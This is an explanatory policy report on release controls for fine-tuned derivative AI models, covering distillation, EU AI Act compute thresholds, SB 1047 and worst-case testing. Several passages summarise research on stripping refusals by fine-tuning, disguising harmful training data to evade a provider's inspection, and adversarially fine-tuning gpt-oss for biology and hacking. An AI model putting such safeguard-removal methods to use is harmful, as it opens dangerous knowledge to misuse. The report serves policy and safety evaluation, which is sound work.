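# Release controls for fine-tuned models as capable as foundation models

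## What derivative models are and why release controls are proposed

A derivative model is an AI model made by changing an existing one, usually a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are families of foundation models. Training a foundation model takes an enormous amount of computing, but changing one can take very little. Sometimes the result is a comparable derivative, a model that performs as well as current foundation models, either overall or in one risk area such as biology or hacking.

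Release controls are conditions on releasing a model to the public. For derivative models as capable as foundation models, the proposed controls would require the maker to build in monitoring before release, open access in stages, and release the model only after a named person or body has agreed. They are proposed because governments have aimed most of their safety rules at the few, mostly well-funded organisations that train foundation models, so someone who modifies one of those models may not be covered by any of the rules.

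### How people make derivatives

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and nearly every derivative model comes from changing them again.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller, more specialised dataset, which adjusts the model's weights. Researchers built Meditron, a medical model, from Llama this way. A variant that needs less computing power keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which is stored separately and applied when the model runs.

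In distillation, a strong "teacher" model generates answers to many questions, often with the working shown, and the developer fine-tunes a weaker "student" model on those answers. The student therefore derives from two models, the one that provided its starting weights and the teacher that provided part of its ability.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same internal layout, for instance by averaging the corresponding weights. It needs no training and uses almost no computing, which is a problem for any rule that measures a modification by the computing it used.

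*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another organisation's foundation model a downstream developer. The term includes people who don't change the weights and only write software around the model, such as a program that lets it act as an agent. The organisation that trained the original model is the upstream developer.

### Who stands between the original model and its users

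A downstream developer's options depend on how the upstream developer shares the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can monitor requests, filter answers and close accounts. Many providers also sell fine-tuning this way. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the customised copy.

Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines and change it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that releasing the weights is irreversible. If a serious flaw turns up, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason not to.

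Other parties sit along the way too. Williams and colleagues set out the chain roughly like this:

| Actor | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and cloud providers | Supply the machines that train and run models | Nvidia, Amazon Web Services |
| Data providers | Supply the data for training | Common Crawl, Scale AI |
| Upstream developers | Design and train foundation models | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
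| Model hubs and hosting providers | Make models available to downstream developers | Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon Bedrock |
| Downstream developers | Fine-tune or otherwise modify models | The makers of Meditron and Vicuna, individual hobbyists |
| Distribution platforms | Offer applications that run on the models | Apple's App Store, OpenAI's GPT Store |
| Users | Use the applications, at work or at home | Finance companies, medical patients |

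One company can hold several of these positions at once, as OpenAI does, but nobody in the chain sees all of it. The upstream developer can't foresee every change others will make. The downstream developer may not know how the original model was made or what its safeguards depend on, and so may break those safeguards without noticing. A conscientious developer with access to the weights can look for problems and fix them in ways that a customer fine-tuning through a provider's servers can't.

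### How a derivative becomes riskier than its parent

A modification can raise risk by making the model more capable, for example by teaching it to use a search engine. Davidson and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Williams and colleagues rely on heavily, measured this as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the original training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain of more than five, and many had a gain of more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modification can raise risk even when the person making it has good aims. If a security firm makes a model better at finding holes in its clients' software, the model also gets better at finding holes in other software.

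A modification can also weaken a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse, for example, to advise on acquiring chemical weapons. Gade and colleagues cheaply undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a mid-sized Meta model, and largely preserved its abilities. This kind of fine-tuning adds no dangerous knowledge, but it removes the refusals that kept users from whatever dangerous knowledge the model already contained.

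Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found that this can happen with common, harmless data sets, in both hosted and open models. A determined customer can also bypass the safeguards on a hosted model. Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

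All of these are laboratory results. When Williams and colleagues looked for verified cases of a downstream developer causing concrete harm, they found surprisingly few. The clearest candidates were modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which made more realistic deepfakes possible, but they could not say whether particular deepfakes in the news came from modified models. They suspect that the causal link is hard to prove and that journalists seldom ask whether someone had altered the model behind an incident. That seems plausible, but the case for controls still rests mostly on demonstrations and the trend in model capabilities, with few documented incidents.

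### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-known case of transferring capability from a large model to smaller ones dates from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering, together with six smaller models. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 training examples it had prepared using R1.

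DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and that a Qwen-based model with 32 billion weights, trained to imitate R1, scored 72.6%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model of the time, scored 63.6%. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers. That model scored only 47.0%.

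The smallest student model had 1.5 billion weights, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. It scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. A derivative can therefore outperform a foundation model in one subject and fall well behind it in another, so a single benchmark score isn't enough to compare them.

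Other people then built on the students. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph*, a 2025 study of historical celebrities from Hunan province, is a typical example. One of its four starting models was a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek–Qwen student, which was fine-tuned again to extract facts about people from text. R1 also changed what companies were willing to publish. In its spring survey of open models, Hugging Face (2026) describes a broad shift toward open release in China after R1. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

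The larger change since then is in the parent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives a gap of two to five months. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. Someone who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 for programming therefore needs only a small gain to match the frontier. In science, a derivative would need a much larger gain. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models scored under 10%.

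### How many derivatives exist

Hugging Face, the main hub for open models, now holds more than three million public models, including more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's account of the autumn survey. The hub's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times that of Llama alone, which implies roughly 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, which fits the autumn figure well.

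Alibaba claimed a much higher number, more than 300,000 derivatives, in a statement carried by Fortune (2026). Part of the difference may come from where models are hosted, since Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, and Hugging Face counts only activity on its own site, as TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out. The definition of a derivative may also matter. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Anyone who quotes a figure for derivatives should say how they were counted.

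*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter method. It identifies derivatives by the label that names a model's parent, and counts only those that derive from about 1,500 prominent language models and have more than five downloads. It excludes copies that only repackage a model for home computers. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Because the label records where a model's weights came from, a count that relies on it can miss the teacher in a distillation.

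Derivative models can themselves be modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* traced which models were built from which and found that 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. The modifiers are often sizable companies. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese business news article from 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's summer report found that most American open models above 100 billion weights from the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones.

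These totals overstate the regulatory problem. The same summer report found that 85.6% of models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Many derivatives are compressed copies or small specialist tools that are clearly not frontier models. Derivatives as capable as foundation models must be a small fraction, though no survey has counted them. A dangerous model with few downloads is still a risk, since one determined user is enough to cause harm.

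### Where the three controls come from

Seger and colleagues made most of the case for release controls in 2023. They argued that some highly capable models, which they expected soon, would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". In ordinary software, openness tends to help defenders, because more people find and fix the bugs. They thought openness would favour attackers in the case of powerful models, because attackers can strip safeguards and add abilities by fine-tuning, while repairs to a model are slow, difficult and unlikely to reach every copy.

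They suggested replacing open release with gradual or staged release and with structured access, in which people use the model through the developer's servers. Structured access makes it possible to monitor use and enforce limits. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high, possibly through licensing. Their proposals focused mainly on the original developer and treated derivatives as a hazard that the developer should allow for by asking, before release, how others might fine-tune the model for misuse.

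Later work began to consider those who modify models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before Sale* (2023) and Carpenter and Ezell's 2024 paper on whether an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration could approve frontier AI both examined regulatory approval. Williams and colleagues cite both among the works suggesting that downstream modifications may need separate measures. They also ask who should owe the duties, focusing on the EU and the UK and assuming that governments there will regulate upstream developers in any case.

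### Who should carry the duty

One approach is to legally require downstream developers to register, document their changes, test the modified model, add safeguards, and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a risky modification without waiting for the upstream developer. Well-meaning developers would know what the law required of them. Even a light requirement such as registration would show the regulator who these developers are and what they are building.

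Williams and colleagues object that this would cover a large number and wide variety of people. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, so some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules and hope enforcement is weak. There may not be enough experts to write and check safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for so many models. And a developer who can't examine the original model's internals may be unable to find the danger, let alone fix it.

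Another option is to keep the duties on the original developer. The law would require it to test how modifications could raise risk, monitor fine-tuning on its servers, vet customers, restrict certain changes, and leave a safety margin for changes it can't prevent. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several of them say they already do. But the regulator would have no direct authority over the person who made the dangerous change. A company could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Original developers might also respond by banning modification outright or storing customers' conversations for long periods, and either would give them more power over everyone who relies on their models.

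Governments could also rely on guidance and liability law instead of creating new duties. Voluntary guidance needs no legislation and lets officials try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Tort law, under which people sue for harm caused by carelessness, can cover dangers that no rule-writer foresaw, and it penalises only harm that has occurred. The two can work together, since a court may consider official guidance when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. But both give developers only weak incentives. Thousands of small developers may never read the guidance. Courts develop doctrine slowly, and a victim would have to prove that a particular developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, even though the developer would hold most of the evidence.

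Williams and colleagues recommend combining the routes, in order. Governments should issue guidance for both groups now. Any regulation of upstream developers should require them to account for likely modifications. Meanwhile, governments should track harms, check whether modified models caused them, and be ready to impose duties on a narrow set of downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Those developers would register and then show either that their changes had not raised risk to that level or that they had dealt with the risk.

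The order makes sense for hosted models but is harder to justify for open weights, which account for most of the derivatives in Hugging Face's counts. An upstream developer can't monitor, vet or cut off somebody who has already downloaded the file, and Williams and colleagues concede that many upstream duties would be impractical for open models. The upstream developer can act only before release, by finding out what a capable modifier could make of the model and withholding the weights if the answer is bad enough. After release, only the modifier and the hub can act. Williams and colleagues leave the question of duties for hubs to further research.

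## Deciding which derivative models the controls should cover

Whether the controls cover a derivative model should depend on both how dangerous the finished model could be and how much of that danger the modifier added. Capability alone is not enough to decide this, because most derivatives inherit it from the original model. A compressed copy of GLM-5.3, for example, is roughly as capable as GLM-5.3, but requiring everyone who repackages the file to go through a release process would achieve little.

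Williams and colleagues set two conditions for placing duties on a downstream developer. Its changes must have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or be likely enough to have done so, and regulating it as well as the upstream developer must meaningfully reduce that risk. Nobody can check either condition by inspecting a model's weights, so regulators use a proxy that is easier to observe. Williams and colleagues want a proxy that tracks risk closely, is easy to measure and hard to game, and doesn't burden harmless developers. None of the tests they list meets all of these criteria.

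### The candidate tests

| Test | How well it tracks risk | Ease of measurement | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for the modification | Poorly, since cheap changes can be dangerous | Fairly easy | Stop just below the limit, or train more efficiently |
| Cost of the modification | Poorly, for the same reason | Fairly easy | Stop just below the limit |
| Type of change | Well for altered safeguards, badly for "any fine-tuning" | Fairly easy | Use a technique the rule doesn't name |
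| Type of training data | Well for a few risks, such as chemical weapons | Hard at the borders | Disguise the data |
| Measured gain in capability | Well, for the abilities tested | Needs testing, after the change | Test half-heartedly |
| Whether the original safety argument still holds | Well, if the argument was sound | Needs the argument and someone who can judge it | Read the argument generously |

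Williams and colleagues don't discuss how a developer might game the last three, but it's easy to work out. Halawi's team got harmful training data past OpenAI's inspection by disguising it, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason not to look too hard for new abilities.

Regulators like to set thresholds using training compute because it is a single number. Developers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and can estimate the total from their hardware records or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A limit on training cost works similarly, but the amount of compute it allows changes with the price of chips.

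The type of change is more informative when the rule specifies the right one. Removing safeguards is a fairly good sign of some risks, but a rule covering all fine-tuned models would include nearly every derivative on Hugging Face. If the rule instead lists forbidden data, somebody must decide where data on biological weapons ends and ordinary biology begins.

A criterion based on measured capability fits the purpose of the controls more closely, but a developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered. A small developer may also not be able to afford the tests.

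Under the safety-argument test, what a modifier has to check depends on why the upstream developer says its model is safe. If the developer argues that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, a modifier has to check that the modified model still can't. If the developer argues instead that the model refuses such requests, anyone who removes the refusals has broken the argument, and no capability test is needed to show it. Aviation regulators similarly treat a change as minor if it doesn't appreciably affect an aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength or reliability, and they may treat an extensive redesign as a new aircraft.

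The difficulty is that the original developer must have made a safety argument, and the modifier must be able to see it. A careful developer releasing open weights should already have assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. If it showed the model to be safe under that assumption, then, oddly, removing them does not invalidate the argument.

Some of the other tests Williams and colleagues list are easy to apply but don't measure danger well. One is company size, but a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals about as well as a large firm can. Another is control over the weights, which identifies people who can fix problems but would put the burden mostly on open models.

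### Why computing misses cheap changes

The standard evidence here is *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), in which Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain. According to Williams and colleagues, the techniques it covered included teaching a model to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, writing software that lets it act as an agent, having it generate several answers and pick the best, and fine-tuning it on better data. Prompting and agent software involve no training, so a test based on training compute scores them zero.

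A compute test can greatly underestimate what a fine-tuned model can do. For example, a developer might fine-tune a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using 1% of that compute, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. If the compute-equivalent gain is five, the result performs on the relevant benchmark like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 400% more than the base model used.

Davidson and colleagues measured these gains on particular benchmarks, so a gain of five in mathematics doesn't mean a gain of five in biology. They also studied models from 2023 and earlier. As of 2026, developers train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so a modifier who adds them again can't count on the same improvement.

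But the basic finding has held up. A later example is DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on the AIME. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same network that Alibaba had trained, so the ratio of the computing each company used is roughly the ratio of the text each trained it on. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each of DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 examples ran to 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through the whole set three times, the total would be 24 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the original training.

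### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model). The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also write technical documentation. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

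The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced.

The Act doesn't settle when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

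Sometimes the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it either. The Commission then substitutes a fixed limit:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Otherwise it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The substitutes are usually much stricter than the main rule. If a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who doesn't know it can use only 3.3 × 10^22, about one-ninetieth as much, and so has good reason to find out. For many open models, modifiers should be able to estimate the figure, because the developer has published the number of weights and the amount of training text, and the Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%.

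The Commission set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training on a given set of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be harder on people who modify large models. A proportional limit is even-handed, but it allows the most extra compute for the most capable base models. If a base model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching one third, which is nearly seventeen times the compute at which the Act presumes an entire model to be among the most advanced.

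The threshold also handles successive modifications poorly, because the Commission gives no method for adding them together. Suppose three developers in a row each add 30% to the training of the model they received, and each treats that model as the original. The final model has had 2.2 times the training of the first, but no developer has crossed the threshold.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission promises to look at individual cases, so in principle it could find a significant change below one third. But in its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. A developer well below the mark will probably not be treated as a provider.

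A developer above the one-third threshold may also have few duties. If the base model has no systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions for the open-source exemption, it doesn't have to provide the documentation. None of these duties includes testing the model before release. Testing is required only for models with systemic risk, including those released under an open licence. If the base model has systemic risk and the modifier passes the one-third threshold, the modified model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

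### Whether the rule changed in 2026

The one-third rule doesn't seem to have changed. The main amendment to the AI Act this year was the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists nothing in it about modifiers. The same summary gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, which could suggest a new version, but the July date at least looks like a slip because the European Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. The Commission was still giving the one-third rule and both substitutes on its AI Act help site in April 2026, and commented that few modifications may currently meet the rule.

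Enforcement did change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may not do so quickly. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

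### The three-condition test

Williams and colleagues propose something quite different for the narrow set of downstream developers they would regulate. They ask three questions.

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier owes nothing. The aim is to close a gap in the existing rules without extending them to new families of models.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it is covered. Regulators could make an exception where the upstream developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed.
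3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it is covered as well.

For the third question, they suggest three warning signs that a regulator could name: the upstream developer warned against that kind of change, the modified model is significantly better at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the modification used a lot of compute. Their example figure for compute is 10% of the threshold at which the regime starts to cover foundation models. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the figure is 10^24 FLOP, regardless of the base model's size.

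The same paper has a second 10% threshold that is easy to confuse with this one. In a list of possible duties for upstream developers, Williams and colleagues mention blocking or checking any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the compute that trained the original model. That would limit what a provider lets its customers do and wouldn't affect who is regulated.

The safeguards question is the big improvement on the EU rule because it applies regardless of the size of the change, though it depends on what the modifier knew. Qi's team found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and a developer who never checks may honestly say it didn't know. The third question is even vaguer, since developers have to judge their own risk. Williams and colleagues accept this vagueness so that the rule can cover new techniques. They also admit that some developers won't be able to calculate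 how much compute they used, and suggest measuring the amount of fine-tuning data instead.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's full duties.

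The bill dealt with cheap modifications by keeping the original developer responsible for them. A model modified below either figure was a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. California passed a different law, SB 53, a year later.

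### Two derivatives under the three rules

Suppose a company has trained a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The maker of derivative A trains it further with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to make it more capable. The maker of derivative B uses only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, just to remove the safeguards.

| Rule | Derivative A | Derivative B |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known (limit 3 × 10^24) | Covered, at 44% of the original | Not covered, at 0.06% |
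| EU, original compute unknown (limit 3.3 × 10^22) | Covered | Not covered |
| Williams and colleagues, if regulation starts at 10^25 | Not covered, because the base isn't | Not covered, because the base isn't |
| Williams and colleagues, if regulation starts at 10^23 | Probably covered, with compute as a warning sign | Covered, because the maker removed safeguards |
| SB 1047 | Not covered, because the base isn't | Not covered, because the base isn't |

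B falls below the EU compute limit by a factor of 600, but an earlier draft would have covered it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office first proposed a fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifiers of general-purpose models. That limit would also have covered a harmless translation model made with the same amount of compute, so it would have covered B more or less by chance.

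One argument for leaving B out works only when the base model has systemic risk. The European Commission justifies duties for large modifications partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effect of small ones, including the removal of safeguards, and should deal with them in its own risk assessment. But B's base model is just under 10^25, so unless the Commission designates it specially, its developer has no duty to assess systemic risk either, and nobody is responsible for B.

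SB 1047 and the three-condition test have a similar gap because both start with the base model. If the base model had been large enough to fall under SB 1047, A and B would both have counted as derivatives, and the original developer would have been responsible for them.

An organisation writing its own release process can combine these rules. It could start with the questions that are easiest to answer, which are whether safeguards were altered, whether the training data was sensitive and whether the upstream developer gave any warning. A yes to any of them would be enough for a full review. Compute above a low threshold could also trigger one, but falling below the threshold shouldn't exempt a model, because a reviewer can infer almost nothing about risk from low compute.

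### Whether the base model's compute counts

The duties of derivative A's maker also depend on whether the base model's compute is added to the compute used to modify it. The base took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification 4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. If the two are added, A passes the 10^25 line and its maker has the heavier duties. Otherwise, its maker only has some paperwork to do.

The European Commission doesn't directly say whether a fine-tuned model can gain systemic-risk status when its base model lacks it. In the part of its guidelines on modifiers, the only route it describes is for models whose base model already has that status. The annex on counting compute suggests a second route. There the Commission says that when a developer builds a model from existing weights, for example by using them as a starting point, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the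 cumulative total. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, and the Act's threshold also refers to the cumulative compute used for training.

So the better reading is probably that the figures should be added together, and that A's maker should notify the Commission. The notice is due within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of the maker learning that it will. The maker can argue at the same time that A isn't among the most advanced models, and in 2026 it might have a decent case if A is only slightly above 10^25. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason to drop the classification.

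If someone merges two models by averaging them, and each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total under the annex is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold, so the merged model is presumed to have systemic risk. But the person who merged them did almost no training. If only that person's own training counts as the modification, the merged model has no new provider.

For a distilled model, the Commission leaves the compute that trained the teacher model out of the cumulative total. The developer must count the compute used to generate training examples if the examples are private, but not if they are publicly available.

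### A real case, Composer 2

Developers rarely publish how much compute a modification took. A partial exception is Composer 2, a programming model released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. After users noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's identifier, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

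Taken at face value, this means Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the EU's one-third limit. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, including those used to train the earlier model it was built on. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a rough estimate of Moonshot's compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's would then be around 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold even without counting Moonshot's.

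This estimate could be far off, because Robinson didn't give a figure in FLOP or explain what the share included. Cursor also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate attempts at a task. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Still, about eight ninths of Cursor's compute would have to be excluded before it fell below the one-third threshold, so Composer 2 looks like one of the few modifications the EU rule was written to cover.

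The Cursor case also shows how much these tests depend on disclosure. Cursor didn't name the base model at launch, so outsiders couldn't calculate the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original, check whether the base model was regulated or look up its safety argument. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, which requires every business to be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies. The equivalent would be for each downstream developer to record which model it started from and how it changed that model.

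## Testing what a derivative model can do

Once the controls cover a derivative, its maker has to find out how dangerous the model could be in the hands of the people who will get it. This takes more than one test, because a model's behaviour depends on which safeguards are still in place, and a score means little without other models' scores on the same test. The maker can test the model under the mildest conditions first, work up to the harshest, and then make three comparisons.

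| What the tester runs | What the result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The derivative as users will meet it | How much harmful help an ordinary user would get | Whatever the safeguards are hiding |
| The same model without the provider's outer safeguards, such as filters | Whether the model refuses without help | Abilities behind the refusals |
| The model after worst-case modification | Roughly the most a skilled attacker could get from it | Attackers better than the tester, and later techniques |
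| The base model | What the modifier added | Whether the base model was already too dangerous |
| The strongest open-weight model | What the release adds to what anyone can download | The total danger, if open models are already dangerous |
| The strongest closed model | How far the derivative is from the frontier | What attackers can actually get from the closed model |

For a hosted model, the as-released test approximates what the public will get, and the test without filters shows what happens if someone gets past them. For open weights, neither test shows much about what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, therefore consider it necessary to give such models worst-case testing, which measures what a model can do after a capable adversary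 has modified it.

The base model and the derivative need the same treatment before a tester compares their scores. Suppose that, with refusals removed, a derivative scores 45% on questions about dangerous biology and its base model scores 42%. The derivative's maker added 3 points. If the tester had removed only the derivative's refusals, the base model might have scored 20% because it refused most of the questions, and the maker would seem to have added 25 points.

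The result for a closed model also depends on whether its safeguards are on. Testing it with refusals removed, which usually only its developer can arrange, measures what frontier models can do. The result with safeguards on is the better baseline for marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible), because it is closer to what an attacker can already get.

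### What refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much danger a model's refusals hide. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, each before and after removing the safeguards.

They knew of no benchmark for grading a model's answers to requests for real weapons instructions, and publishing one would be dangerous, so they combined two safer measures. The first was accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but track dangerous knowledge. The second was compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answered rather than refused.

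effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. That rise would take the product of accuracy and compliance from about 0.04 to 0.81 at 85% accuracy, and from about 0.03 to 0.52 at 55% accuracy.

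The gap in scores between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models widened with size in both families. The safeguarded models' scores stayed roughly flat, apart from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model that complied unusually often. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would have concluded that a large model was about as harmless as a small one.

The product is a crude measure. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but answered everything would still score about 0.25, and picking the right option is much easier than giving someone usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that two families aren't enough to establish a general pattern. Both families are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern probably still holds for models that rely mainly on refusals.

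The method of removing safeguards also affected the result. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that needs no training caused almost no loss. Multiple-choice scores didn't reflect this damage, so a tester relying on them could slightly damage the model without noticing and then underestimate how capable a more careful attacker's model would be.

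Even a well-meaning developer should measure refusals again after fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken them, though the models they tested are now several generations old. The toolkit from Dombrowski's team includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless training examples so that other developers can check for this accidental loss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

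Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, that came with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI released it in August 2025. In the study behind that decision, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in two risk areas, biology and hacking. They left out a third area that OpenAI tracks, whether models can improve themselves, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

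OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build the original model from scratch. In that role, they made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking. The hacking copy practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string. OpenAI didn't release the modified weights.

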